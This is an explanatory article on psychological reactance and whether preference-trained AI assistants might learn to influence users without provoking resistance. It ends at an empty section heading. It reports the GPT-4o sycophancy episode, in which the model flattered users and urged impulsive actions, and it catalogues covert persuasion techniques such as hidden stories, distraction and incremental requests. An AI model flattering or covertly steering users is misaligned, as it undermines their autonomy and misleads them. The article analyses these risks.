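# Psychological reactance and whether AI assistants learn to persuade without triggering it

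## What is psychological reactance, and why does it matter for AI assistants?

Psychological reactance is the motivation to restore a freedom that a person feels someone is threatening or taking away. The psychologist Jack Brehm set out the theory in 1966, and researchers in health communication, marketing and psychotherapy have since used it to explain why people resist advice, including advice that would help them. Reactance matters for AI assistants such as ChatGPT because developers train them partly on people's approval, and people may not approve of responses that make them feel pressured.

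A user might tell an assistant that they feel fine now and are going to stop taking the blood-pressure tablets their doctor prescribed. The assistant could reply that they must not stop and have to take the tablets every day. Or it could ask why they want to stop and whether they would consider talking to the doctor first. Both replies discourage stopping, but the first is more likely to make the user defensive.

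Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, asked 158 participants to imagine being someone about to break a good resolution. In one scenario, the character had resolved to eat better after learning that a poor diet had given them hypertension, but now wanted fries and a Coke. Participants typed the character's intention to a chatbot, and OpenAI's GPT-4o replied with either a flat instruction ("you should not") or a polite suggestion. On seven-point scales, anger averaged 2.45 after the instruction and 1.73 after the suggestion, and perceived threat to freedom averaged 2.75 and 2.00 respectively. Participants also rated the suggestion more persuasive, at 3.44 against 2.62.

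These reactions were mild. Every average was below the midpoint of 4, so even the people who got the instruction mostly denied that it had angered them. The dinner was hypothetical, and the researchers measured how persuasive the message seemed, not what anyone ate. Some of the polite messages also gave a reason, such as better health, while the blunt examples gave none, so tone may not explain the whole difference.

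The evidence on taking medication is correlational. De las Cuevas, Peñate and Sanz (2014), in *The relationship of psychological reactance, health locus of control*, gave questionnaires to 119 psychiatric outpatients in Tenerife, most of them with depression. About half counted as not taking their medication as prescribed, and that half scored higher on a scale of general proneness to reactance (3.50 against 3.04 out of 5 on its emotional items). But the measure of adherence was crude, because a single "yes" to any of four questions put a patient in the non-adherent group. One of the four was about ever forgetting a dose, which is weak evidence of defiance. The data also don't cover how doctors spoke to the patients.

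*Adherence to Oral Contraception in Young Women* (2021) reports that, among women who took the pill to avoid pregnancy, reactance explained missed pills better than any other factor. Among women who took it for a gynaecological complaint, missed pills were instead associated with beliefs about the medicine. The link between reactance and taking medicine therefore seems to depend on what the medicine is for, so it might or might not hold in the blood-pressure case.

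### Brehm's four steps

Brehm's book opens with everyday questions, such as why a child sometimes does the opposite of what its parents ask and why anyone would dislike receiving a favour (reprinted in *Understanding Psychological Reactance*, Steindl, Jonas and colleagues, 2015). His answer has four steps.

Reactance starts with a freedom, which in this theory means a person's belief that they can act, feel or think in a certain way. Reynolds-Tylus (2019) points out in *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication* that threatening a freedom arouses no reactance if the person does not believe they have it. For example, an order to cut his hair may arouse no reactance in a conscript who does not believe he can choose its length. The user with the tablets knows that nobody can make them swallow one, so pressure to take them can arouse reactance.

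The next element is a threat, meaning anything that makes the freedom harder to exercise. A ban eliminates a freedom, while advice and pressure only threaten it. *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026) points out that kind acts can also threaten a freedom, since a favour can leave people feeling pressed to return it. In most experiments, one group reads a message full of freedom-threatening language, such as "must", "ought" and "should", and another reads the same advice with "perhaps" and "maybe". People also tend to feel more threat from a source with power or authority over them, and *Communication Skills for Patient Engagement* (2016) raises the possibility that the unequal standing of doctor and patient is itself a threat. A chatbot has no such power over its user, although it can sound like an expert.

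Reactance itself is the third step, an unpleasant arousal that drives the person to get the freedom back. It grows with the importance of the freedom and the size of the threat, but seems to weaken when the restriction is certain. Steindl and colleagues describe research from 2012 in which people reacted against a restriction that might still fall through, but talked themselves into accepting one that was sure to take effect. Advice from an assistant is always like the uncertain restriction, because the user can ignore it.

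The last step is restoration, and the direct way to do it is to do the forbidden thing, which here means stopping the tablets. Researchers call it a boomerang effect when a message produces the opposite of what its sender wanted. Rosenberg and colleagues give two examples from American colleges. Underage students drank more after the legal drinking age rose from 18 to 21, and in a 1991 study, forceful anti-drinking messages raised students' drinking more than mild ones did.

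People can also restore a threatened freedom indirectly. They may come to value the forbidden option more, or dismiss the source as biased or ignorant. Some watch others do what they cannot, and some exercise a related freedom, such as a student who smokes after a campaign scolds them about binge drinking. The user in the opening case might find life without tablets more appealing, or decide that a chatbot knows nothing about medicine. They might also keep taking the tablets but skip the next check-up. So a boomerang effect is only one possible sign of reactance, and its absence is weak evidence that the person felt none.

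### How researchers measure it

For almost forty years, researchers had no accepted way to measure reactance. Brehm thought it couldn't be measured directly, so they inferred it from its supposed effects: people did the opposite of what they were told, insulted the source, or found the restricted option more attractive. This invited circular reasoning, and Reynolds-Tylus complains that it became too common to blame reactance whenever a persuasive appeal failed. The drinking-age example has the same weakness, because a count of drinks doesn't show why students drank them.

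In 2005 the communication researchers James Dillard and Lijiang Shen tried to open the box. They ran two experiments, one about flossing and one about student drinking, in which they varied how strongly a message threatened the reader's freedom. Then they compared four accounts of what happens between the threat and the reader's attitude:

- Reactance is counterarguing, that is, thinking of reasons against the message while receiving it.
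- Reactance is anger.
- It is both, and each has its own separate effect on attitudes.
- It is both, so mixed together that nobody can separate their effects.

The fourth account, now known as the intertwined model, fitted best on both topics, and anger and negative thoughts contributed about equally. Other researchers later tested a fifth account, in which anger comes first and produces the counterarguments, but the intertwined model fitted better. A 2013 meta-analysis of 20 studies with 4,942 participants also supported the intertwined model.

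Researchers measure state reactance, the reactance a person feels at a given moment, as a combination of anger and negative thoughts. Participants rate from 0 to 4 how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated a message made them, and write down whatever went through their minds as they read it. Research assistants split this text into single thoughts, remove feelings and irrelevant remarks, sort the rest into supportive, neutral and negative, and count the negative ones. The sorting can be unreliable because a coder has to guess whether a thought like "Is this claim true?" is an objection or an honest question. Some later teams have let participants code their own thoughts.

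Bad grammar or an ugly font in a message can also cause anger and objections, so researchers first measure perceived freedom threat separately. Dillard and Shen measure it with four short statements, including that the message "tried to make a decision for me" and "tried to pressure me". In *When Visual Communication Backfires*, Bünzli, Dillard and colleagues (2025) state that perceived threat produces reactance, which lowers persuasion, and that threat affects persuasion only through reactance. In their two Swiss experiments on environmental posters, an angry face or a photograph taken from a low angle was enough to raise perceived threat, so forceful wording is only one trigger.

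All four threat items concern something the reader has noticed, so a message that steered people without their noticing would score close to zero, as would one that did not try to influence them at all. This limits the main instrument's usefulness for studying whether AI assistants learn to persuade without triggering resistance.

Trait reactance is a person's general tendency to react in this way. The best-known scale for measuring it, the 14-item Hong Psychological Reactance Scale, contains statements such as "I find contradicting others stimulating". Psychologists disagree about what such scales measure. Rosenberg and colleagues report criticism that they explain little and may only measure mood. The Tenerife study, which used the Hong scale, gives this criticism some support, because scores rose with the severity of depression (correlations of 0.28 for the emotional items and 0.42 for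 the cognitive ones). But the patients who took their medication and those who did not were about equally depressed, so low mood probably does not explain the whole difference between the two groups.

### Two things that resemble reactance

A user may argue back for reasons other than reactance. In *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015) distinguish reactance, which is a response to a threat to freedom, from two other motives for resisting a message: concern about deception and reluctance to change.

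The worry about deception draws on persuasion knowledge, which is a person's awareness that someone is trying to persuade them, and how. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) introduced the idea to describe how consumers cope with advertising and selling. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) describes it as consumers' literacy in common marketing tactics, together with their assumptions about what marketers hope to gain. If a user suspects that the company behind an assistant earns money from a pharmacy, they may distrust even the gentlest question, and may find it more suspicious than a blunter approach.

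Ordinary disagreement requires neither motive. The user may get dizzy on the tablets and judge that the risk of a fall outweighs the benefit. That judgement may be mistaken, but it would be the same whether the assistant was polite or rude. An assistant that dismissed it as prickliness would miss something the doctor ought to hear.

Counterarguing can occur in all three cases, so researchers cannot identify reactance from objections alone and also look for perceived threat and anger. Even with these measures, reactance is hard to separate from persuasion knowledge. Fransen and colleagues cite findings that people who learn of a message's persuasive intent often feel reactance, which makes them more attentive to the persuader's tactics. Another of Dillard and Shen's freedom-threat items, "The message tried to manipulate me", reads more like a measure of persuasion knowledge. A third chatbot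 style tested by Cox and colleagues may also show the overlap. This version seemed to reveal its disapproval by accident, with an "um" and a hasty correction, before making a mild suggestion. It scored 2.83 on threat to freedom, about the same as the flat instruction. Participants may have seen that the mild suggestion hid a firm opinion, but the experiment cannot establish this.

### How an assistant learns from approval

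A language model is initially trained to predict text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from a large model with no further training. Given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model supplies George W. Bush, then continues with rambling text about executive orders, plant breeders' rights and the calendar. To turn such a model into an assistant, developers first train it on examples of good answers, so it learns to respond to requests.

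Then they collect preferences. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. From many such choices the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. It gives each answer a score r, and in the standard form, the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two scores fixes the odds:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

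If raters choose the gentle question over the order in 70 of 100 comparisons, the score fitted to their choices is about 0.85 higher for the gentle question, regardless of why they chose it.

In the final stage, the assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. The whole sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it is the best-known form of preference training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey with the same title as the book, treats people's choices as noisy and partial evidence of what they want. It also covers direct preference optimisation, a shortcut that trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

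Preference training is now only one part of how developers train models. They also use tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, where training doesn't depend on anyone's approval. Lambert assigns style and subtle, hard-to-quantify preferences to preference training. How to talk to someone who wants to stop taking their tablets surely belongs there too, since no program can check the response against an answer key.

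In user-feedback training, the ratings come from users instead of hired raters, for instance through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a reply. The person who rates the advice to keep taking the tablets is then the person who received it.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in which such a signal probably did harm. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o with several changes, including an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept this behaviour in check, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Its first statement,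 *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much weight on short-term feedback.

This behaviour is called sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user beyond what the facts support. A sycophantic assistant would tell the user with the tablets that they know their own body best. This would be unlikely to arouse reactance, because it only encourages the user to do what they already intended.

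If a user wants to stop taking their tablets, a model that orders them to continue might get a low rating. The model could avoid this by sycophantically agreeing with the user, or by explaining the risks of stopping and leaving the decision to them. It could also keep pushing them to take the tablets through friendly questions, chosen because they work and worded so that the user doesn't feel pressured. All three responses could get the same high rating. If resistance lowers ratings, then, training could teach a model either to stop influencing people or to influence them without provoking resistance.

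## How strong is reactance, and is it a good safeguard?

On average, reactance is weak. Commands make people slightly angrier than suggestions do, and people who are angry at a message tend to agree with it slightly less. The best estimates come from meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. Li and Shi (2025), in *Message effects on psychological reactance*, pooled 146 results from 33 studies dated 2005 to 2024 and expressed them as correlations (r). A correlation is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 or −1 when one perfectly predicts the other.

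Freedom-threatening language raised anger (r = .21) and negative thoughts (r = .17) compared with milder wording. Li and Shi report r = .20 for reactance as a whole, but this seems to pool the same evidence again, since its 53 results equal the 28 for anger plus the 25 for negative thoughts. An r of .20 means that a random reader of a forceful message will show more reactance than a random reader of a mild one about 61 times in 100, compared with 50 if the wording made no difference.

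*Ditch the directives*, an article from Li and Shi's own institution, Hong Kong Baptist University, adds that the reaction is stronger to plain text than to video, and when the advice concerns something people do repeatedly. Written advice about a daily tablet meets both conditions, so the average may be too low for it. The article also states that forceful language drives audiences to do the exact opposite of what a message asks. Li and Shi found that persuasion was lower among people with more anger (r = −.23) and more negative thoughts (r = −.18), but these correlations don't establish that people did the opposite, since someone can ignore advice without doing the reverse.

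*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used 35 health studies with 10,658 participants to test a longer chain, in which wording affects perceived freedom threat, which affects state reactance, which affects persuasion. On average, the studies supported every link. Petrova (2026), in *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*, describes the link between threat and reactance as strong, and the link between reactance and persuasion as consistent but fairly weak. Adding more forceful features to a message, such as exclamation marks on top of a "must", did not predict a stronger reaction.

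The 2013 meta-analysis by the communication researcher Stephen Rains compared accounts of what reactance consists of and supported the intertwined model. *Neural Bases of Psychological Reactance* cites a 2016 study that instead favoured negative thoughts alone. Insults and poor arguments also produce anger and negative thoughts together, so the model's good fit to the data does not prove that a threat to freedom caused them. But if Rains is right, anger and negative thoughts are not two separate obstacles for a persuader, so their effects can't simply be added together.

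### How much persuasion reactance costs

Multiplying Li and Shi's correlations gives a rough estimate of the cost. If wording affects anger and anger affects persuasion, the effect that passes through anger is the product of the two:

.21 × (−.23) ≈ −.05

If half of all readers take a piece of advice, an effect of −.05 would mean that about 52 or 53 in every 100 readers of the mild version take it, compared with 47 or 48 in every 100 readers of the forceful version. The same calculation for negative thoughts gives an effect of −.03. The two effects would add up to −.08 if anger and negative thoughts were unrelated, but they are related.

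The most doubtful assumption here is that anger causes the resistance. Experimenters randomly assign the wording people read, but not how angry they get. Smokers who have no intention of quitting may be both angrier at an anti-smoking message and harder to persuade, whatever its tone. If so, −.05 overstates the effect. But the calculation treats everyone as average, so it understates the effect if the people who anger most easily are also the ones whose anger makes them resist most. The two correlations come from different sets of results (28 and 42), so they may not describe the same kinds of people and messages.

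Forceful wording can also affect persuasion in other ways, so −.05 is not its total effect. A command may be clearer than a suggestion, or convey urgency. *Neural Bases of Psychological Reactance* cites research in which commands worked better than suggestions on people who already cared about the issue. Similarly, *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives* (Rode, Dent and Ditto, 2022) reports that messages about the scientific consensus on climate change may cause reactance among conservatives, but finds no meta-analytic evidence that the messages backfire.

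So reactance probably has little effect on the average response when someone reads one health message once. It could still be strong in some people. A gap of five in 100 could come from five people who resist the message and 95 who don't care about its tone. Ma and colleagues found large differences between studies, and in one of the Swiss poster experiments by Bünzli and colleagues, the link between reactance and how effective people thought a poster was ranged from −.21 to −.52 depending on the type of poster. Small effects are also normal in persuasion research, where choosing one form of message over another typically makes a difference of about .10. According to Petrova, *Words that trigger* suggests that the effect could build up as people repeatedly hear bossy advice. That seems plausible for someone who talks to an assistant every day, but these averages can't confirm it.

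### Reactance to good advice

A good safeguard would respond more readily to harmful influence than to helpful influence. Brehm's theory does not predict that reactance does this. People feel reactance when they feel pressured, and they can feel pressured to do something sensible.

The experiments themselves are evidence of false alarms. Ma and colleagues pooled studies on personal health topics such as giving up smoking, where most people would call the advice good. In a typical experiment both groups get the same advice in different words, so any extra reactance comes from the wording rather than the quality of the advice. But this design can't show whether people react more strongly to a forceful message when its advice is bad.

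In *Reactance revisited*, Sprengholz, Betsch and Böhm (2021) asked 973 Germans and 1,394 Americans about two restrictions on COVID-19 vaccination: a mandate, which removed the option to refuse, and a shortage, which removed the option to accept. People who didn't want the vaccine reacted more against the mandate, and people who wanted it reacted more against the shortage. The vaccine was equally safe and effective in both cases, so the difference in reactance came from which choice people were losing.

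Such reactions can spread to other decisions. *Vaccination policy reactance* (Sprengholz, Felgendreff and colleagues, 2021) reports surveys and experiments with 4,629 people in Germany and the United States. It found that reactance to COVID-19 mandates could lower people's intention to get a flu vaccine or follow protective measures.

Reactance does not necessarily determine what people do. In *Do COVID-19 Vaccination Policies Backfire?*, Fayaz-Farkhad and Jung (2023) reviewed research on mandates, vaccination passports and payments, and found little support for the idea that these policies backfire across a population. For example, France's announcement of vaccination certificates raised uptake of first doses by about 24%. However, the policies did not sway people who were strongly hesitant.

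Rains (of the 2013 meta-analysis) and a colleague reported in 2024 that US states with COVID-19 vaccine mandates had lower uptake of boosters and flu vaccines than states that banned such requirements. But they had adjusted for each state's COVID-19 vaccination rate, which mandates may themselves change. In *US states that mandated COVID-19 vaccination see higher, not lower, take-up*, Fitzgerald (2024) removed only that adjustment and found higher uptake in the mandate states, although he warns that neither analysis shows cause and effect. In *How Partisan Policies Can Shape Health Behaviors*, Brosi, Tung and colleagues (2026) compared counties in different states and found that governors' orders banning proof-of-vaccination rules increased first doses. That would fit reactance theory, because a ban removes the threat to people's freedom, but vaccination counts can't show why people got their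 dose.

Mandates therefore produce false alarms in people's feelings and intentions, but there is much less evidence of harm in their behavior. This may not be true of an assistant's advice, which lacks the penalties that can outweigh reactance to a mandate. Not taking medication as prescribed may be a better comparison, but the studies linking it to reactance are correlational.

### Influence that people don't resist

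Reactance can also fail to appear when it would be useful. The best evidence concerns dark patterns, interface designs that confuse users or push them into choices they don't want. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) told a representative sample of American consumers that they were enrolled in an identity-theft protection plan, then varied how hard it was to decline. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, the participants believed their own money was at stake, though nobody paid.

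People who faced a mildly obstructive design were more than twice as likely to stay enrolled as a control group, without a strong backlash. An aggressive design provoked a strong backlash but still kept people enrolled at almost four times the control group's rate. Anger therefore gave people little protection from the mild design, and it didn't lead people who faced the aggressive one to cancel most of the extra enrolments. "Backlash" here isn't the standard measure of state reactance, and the experiment tested a web form rather than a conversation. Still, the mild design influenced people against their interests, and most of them didn't resent it.

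Flattery is closer to what a sycophantic assistant does. In an experiment described by HKUST (the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology), the marketing researchers Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta gave 55 students a leaflet of blatant compliments from a fictional department store and questioned them again three days later. The research, summarised in the American Marketing Association's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals*, found that people discounted the compliments because the motive was obvious, but their first, favourable reaction persisted alongside their scepticism and had more influence on what followed. The experiment was small, and it tests suspicion more directly than reactance. But if flattery works on people who have seen through it, there is little reason to expect reactance to stop it, because a compliment doesn't take any option away.

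### Other defences

People also have defences based on the other two motives for resistance, concern about deception and reluctance to change. Fransen and colleagues propose that people worried about deception will mostly contest a message, attacking its claims, source or tactics. People reluctant to change will instead remind themselves why they hold their view, look for others who share it, or reinterpret the evidence. People who feel their freedom is under threat may both contest the message and reinforce their own view. Fransen and colleagues call this framework preliminary, and knew of no study that had tested how the motives relate to the kinds of resistance.

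Concern about deception comes closest to a defence against falsehood, but it depends on suspicion, which spreads to other messages. Fransen and colleagues cite findings that people misled by one advertisement become sceptical of unrelated ones. Reluctance to change protects false beliefs as well as true ones. For example, when the Lewinsky affair became hard to deny, committed supporters of Bill Clinton began to value honesty in a politician less and intelligence and strong leadership more.

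A sycophantic reply might not trigger any of the three motives. It neither pressures the user nor asks them to change their mind, and the user would be concerned about deception only if they had some reason to suspect that the assistant was telling them what they wanted to hear.

### Who reacts most

Younger people generally show more reactance than older people. One explanation from Fransen and colleagues is that older people see fewer situations as threats because they have learned to cope with the emotions involved. Ma and colleagues also found that results varied with age, gender and type of sample, and Petrova reports hints that reactance reduces persuasion more in men. People who score high on trait reactance feel threatened more often. A persuader could therefore give two people the same advice and meet resistance from only one, even if the advice was equally good or bad for both.

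Culture seems to affect which freedoms people defend more than it affects whether they defend any. Steindl and colleagues describe a study in which people from individualist cultures reacted more to a request to lend out their own company car, while people from collectivist cultures reacted more when another branch wanted to borrow their group's cars. Sittenthaler, Traut-Mattausch and Jonas (2015), in *Observing the restriction of another person*, report that people from collectivist backgrounds also react more strongly to seeing someone else's freedom restricted. *Effects of freedom restoration, language variety, and issue type* found the basic sequence in a non-Western, non-English-speaking setting: perceived threat, then reactance, then a lower opinion of the source.

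### Is reactance worth protecting?

People can react to pressure without knowing anything about the subject. The user with the tablets may be unable to judge a claim about stroke risk, but can tell when someone is pushing them. Reactance also has value, even though it can block good advice. Schumpe and Leander (2025), in *Rebels for a reason*, argue that it serves a need for autonomy that seems essential to well-being, and cite research in which it protected that need by suppressing goals that other people had set.

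Reactance also depends somewhat on whether a restriction seems justified. Steindl and colleagues describe experiments in which people imagined that someone had barred them from visiting a flat they might have wanted to rent. Their heart rate rose immediately if the refusal seemed inappropriate, but only after a delay if they had heard reasons for it. The delay may mean that people considered the reasons first. If so, giving honest reasons for advice could change the reaction legitimately, though a false reason might work just as well if people believed it.

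One reason not to rely on reactance is that others can exploit it. Schumpe and Leander explain the appeal of forbidden things with a theory that the worse an action seems for one goal, the more effective it can seem for another. A mother's warning may therefore make her son's girlfriend more attractive to him. Age limits can make video games more appealing to the children they are supposed to protect. Reactance can also make people more open to peers who offer a way to defy social pressure. A persuader could use this by presenting a bad choice as an act of independence. For example, a user might be more likely to stop taking their tablets if told that doctors just want to keep them on medication than if ordered to stop.

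Reactance is therefore worth protecting as a defence against open pressure, but its absence is poor evidence that influence is harmless. It can also deter companies, because angering customers gives them a reason to stop, but a company that misleads customers gently may receive no complaints. Luguri and Strahilevitz give this as one reason why the case for legal intervention is particularly strong for mild dark patterns. Their other reason is that less educated people were significantly more susceptible to the mild designs than well-educated people.

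## How can influence avoid setting off reactance?

A persuader can avoid reactance by leaving people free to choose, or by keeping them from noticing that someone is trying to choose for them. Both are forms of low-reactance influence.

In *Resistance and Persuasion*, Knowles and Linn (2004) distinguish two ways of changing what someone thinks or does. Alpha strategies add reasons to comply, such as a stronger argument, a free gift or a more expert source. Omega strategies remove reasons to refuse. Their chapter *Approach-Avoidance Model of Persuasion* retells the psychologist Kurt Lewin's story of a child whose toy is floating at the edge of the sea. She runs towards it, gets scared of the waves and stops ten steps away. An adult could get her moving by praising the toy (Alpha) or by holding her hand (Omega). The serpent in Genesis also uses an Omega strategy, because it tells Eve that she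 will not die instead of praising the fruit.

Omega strategies can be honest or dishonest. Wal-Mart's money-back guarantee, another of Knowles and Linn's examples, makes customers less afraid of a bad purchase by removing most of the risk, whereas the serpent talks Eve out of her fear without making the act any less dangerous.

Besides reactance, an Omega strategy can remove distrust, scrutiny or inertia, the three other kinds of resistance that Knowles and Linn list. The fundraising and sales experiments they describe counted donations and purchases, so the results can't show which kind of resistance a technique reduced. In one experiment, 29% of households gave to a cancer charity when collectors made a plain request, and 50% gave when collectors added "Even a penny will help!" The average gift was about the same. The phrase may have made the request feel less like pressure, or it may have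 taken away people's excuse for refusing.

The techniques that bear on reactance take four routes. With the user who wants to stop taking blood-pressure tablets, an assistant could:

- give them a real choice, for instance by suggesting that they ask the doctor about a different drug
- make the same recommendation in less controlling words, and add that the decision is theirs
- hide the attempt to influence them, for instance by telling a story about someone who stopped and regretted it, as if it had only just come up
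- engage another motive, such as curiosity, by promising a surprising fact about the tablets if they keep talking

### Giving people a real choice

Lijiang Shen, who helped develop the standard measure of reactance, tested the effect of choice in 2015 with messages about skin cancer. Reynolds-Tylus reports that students felt less threat to their freedom, and less reactance, when a message recommended two ways to protect themselves (sunscreen or protective clothing) instead of one. The difference was larger when the wording was forceful. In a 2019 experiment, Reynolds-Tylus and colleagues gave people five ways to save energy or water. People who could pick the ones that suited their lifestyle felt less threat than people who had to do all five. But picking a few is also less work than doing all five, which may explain some of this result.

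In both experiments, people could choose only between ways of complying. A student who didn't want to protect their skin at all gained nothing from the second option.

Schumpe and Leander recommend finding out what goal a behaviour serves, then offering another way to reach it. In one experiment they describe, environmental activists watched a video of a violent protest at a construction site. Some also watched a video of peaceful demonstrations and negotiations with policymakers. Those who saw both videos thought the violent group less useful to the cause, liked it less and were less inclined to join it. The experiment shows that alternatives can make a behaviour less appealing, but it didn't test whether they prevent reactance, because the researchers didn't measure reactance and nobody had told the activists to avoid the group.

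If the user with the tablets wants to stop because they feel dizzy, a different drug or dose might solve the problem, which would answer the objection instead of getting round it. Knowles argues for this approach in the University of Arkansas' *Psychologist Teaches State Department Officials Art of Persuading Skeptical Audiences*. In his experience, distracting or subverting resistance works only temporarily, and resistance goes away for good only when someone meets the need behind it.

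A persuader can also offer people an unimportant choice first. Schumpe and colleagues developed the reactance decoy, an object that people evaluate before they see the one the persuader cares about. People who had given their opinion of the decoy reported less reactance to the target product, liked it more and spent longer looking at its advertisement. Warning people that someone is about to persuade them usually makes them harder to persuade, but with a decoy, the warning made people direct more reactance at the decoy and left them more willing to buy the target product.

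### Sounding less controlling

Words such as "perhaps" and "maybe" can help even though they don't change a person's options. Reynolds-Tylus cites a 2003 study in which adolescents who saw a mild anti-tobacco message were less inclined to smoke in future than those who saw an explicit one. But people understand explicit messages more easily, so researchers have also looked for ways to keep a clear instruction and soften it with a separate statement.

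The best-known method is the "but you are free" request. For example, someone asks a stranger for bus fare and adds that the stranger is free to accept or refuse. A 2013 meta-analysis by the communication researcher Christopher Carpenter covered 42 studies and about 22,000 people, according to Vice's *Get What You Want from People*. PsyBlog's *The One (Really Easy) Persuasion Technique Everyone Should Know* reports that the phrase doubled people's chance of saying yes.

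The evidence for telling people "but you are free" to refuse now looks much weaker. Fillon, Souchet and colleagues (2023), in *The Effectiveness of the “But-you-are-free” technique*, combined 52 experiments and found a medium-sized average effect of 0.44 standard deviations. Only seven of the studies had a low risk of bias, and in those the effect was 0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.40. That range includes both no effect and an effect nearly as large as the overall average. Fillon and colleagues also estimated that about 6% of tests of the technique would give a statistically significant result, compared with about 5% by chance alone. The phrase worked better face to face than in other settings, so it may be less effective in a text chat.

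Health researchers have tested a longer version called a restoration postscript, such as "The choice is yours. You are free to decide for yourself." Reynolds-Tylus describes mixed results. In a 2007 study, students who read a message about physical activity felt less threat to their freedom when it included a postscript. In a 2017 study, a postscript to a message about recycling helped only when the message was forceful. A postscript to radio advertisements about organ donation had no effect, but it was under ten words long, compared with more than fifty in the earlier studies.

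A reminder of people's freedom can come before or after a message. Richards, Bessarabova and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Psychological Reactance to Health Promotion Messages*, gave 394 people messages about exercise or nutrition, with the reminder before the message, after it or not at all. Both positions weakened the link between forceful wording and reactance by the same amount. The reminders also improved people's intentions indirectly, through their attitudes, and this effect lasted at least a week.

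Telling people that they are free to refuse is accurate when refusing has no bad consequences for them, as is usually the case with a chatbot, but misleading when a manager adds it to an order. Even when the reminder is true, a persuader may include it because it makes people less likely to refuse.

### Polite chatbots and social robots

In the chatbot experiment by Cox and colleagues, participants also described in their own words how each reply affected what they intended to do. A researcher sorted the answers without knowing which style each one was about. The table gives the share of answers for each style. In the "verbal leakage" style, the chatbot seemed to let its disapproval slip.

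| Chatbot style | No effect on intention | Reconsidered, but no commitment to change | Would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 52% | 37% | 11% |
| Verbal leakage | 40% | 38% | 22% |
| Polite | 27% | 40% | 33% |

The differences are large, but the scenarios were imaginary, and the 316 answers are not fully independent because each participant answered twice. Some participants who got the direct version described a boomerang effect. One wanted to watch television "just to spite the algorithm, even though I knew it was correct."

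Participants found the polite chatbot boring, calling it "generic", "bland" and "monotone", and one expected to forget what it had said. They also rated it the least surprising of the three, at 1.87 out of 7, compared with 2.26 for the direct version and 2.52 for verbal leakage. Cox and colleagues didn't use a boredom scale, so the evidence for boredom is mostly these comments. Participants rated all three versions about equally on how much the replies made them stop and think. Boredom might matter more with an assistant that people use every day, but a study of two short chats can't test that.

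Verbal leakage was an attempt at a compromise. The researchers compare it to a restoration postscript, because both follow something direct with something softer. But anger averaged 2.39, almost the same as for the direct chatbot, and participants felt guiltier than they did with the polite one. Some still found it funny or sassy and appreciated that it challenged them, while others found it rude. This suggests that individual users do not always prefer the style that arouses the least reactance, which could matter if their ratings steer training. Cox and colleagues suggest asking people at the start whether they want a "coach-like" or an "assistant-like" chatbot. Someone who has asked for bluntness may be less likely to take it as a threat, and there is some evidence that people resist commands less when they expect an assertive machine.

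Studies of other machines conflict on whether a more human manner helps. Cox and colleagues cite a study of dietary advice in which commands aroused more reactance as plain text than when they came from a robot with non-verbal social cues. But in a study about sustainability, stronger social cues increased reactance, particularly alongside controlling language. In an experiment with thousands of users, a voice assistant got more engagement and compliance when it used fillers and interjections. Other researchers warn, however, that a machine's apparent slips can arouse reactance if people see them as manipulative. And a rude exercise robot made people work out harder than a polite one did. The studies differ in topic, machine and type of cue, so it is hard to say which difference explains the conflicting results.

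### Hiding the influence

Researchers have studied hidden persuasion mainly through stories. In a 2010 experiment that Reynolds-Tylus describes, students watched either a drama or a non-narrative programme about the consequences of an unplanned teenage pregnancy. Those who watched the drama saw less intent to persuade. Students who saw more intent to persuade felt more reactance, and those who felt more reactance had weaker intentions to practise safer sex, both straight afterwards and two weeks later. A 2016 study of written material for people with diabetes found that stories made readers feel less threat to their freedom and less anger, and prompted fewer counterarguments, than ordinary explanations did.

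Stories may avoid reactance partly by making people empathise with the characters, as well as by concealing the intent to persuade. In Shen's studies of anti-smoking and drink-driving advertisements, people who felt more empathy felt less reactance. Stories aren't always deceptive, since most viewers know that a drama can have a moral. A patient may be less aware of the moral in the therapeutic stories that Knowles and Linn describe, which a therapist builds to mirror the patient's predicament and point to a way out. Because the story is supposedly about someone else, it doesn't arouse the resistance that direct advice would.

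Persuaders can also make it harder for a person to argue back. In a 1964 experiment described by Knowles and Linn, a speech against college fraternities persuaded fraternity members more when they watched a cartoon during it than when they watched the speaker. In a 1976 experiment, students listened to a message about tuition fees while keeping track of flashing lights. The distraction made a weak message more persuasive but a strong one less so, because it reduced the students' ability to tell a good argument from a bad one.

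Confusing wording may work in a similar way. Door-to-door sellers for a charity offered packs of note cards for "three dollars" and sold them to 35% of households. When they said "three hundred pennies" and immediately added that the cards were a bargain, they sold to 65%. Two further studies found similar gaps (70% against 25%, and 65% against 30%). The sellers stated the true price, but the odd phrase seems to have distracted people long enough that they didn't question whether the cards were a bargain.

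Small steps can hide the size of a request. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, the experimenter asked participants to increase the shocks they gave a stranger by 15 volts at a time, rather than asking for 450 volts at the start. This technique suits a chatbot better than a poster, because a chatbot can take many small steps and adjust each one to the user's last reply.

### Engaging another motive

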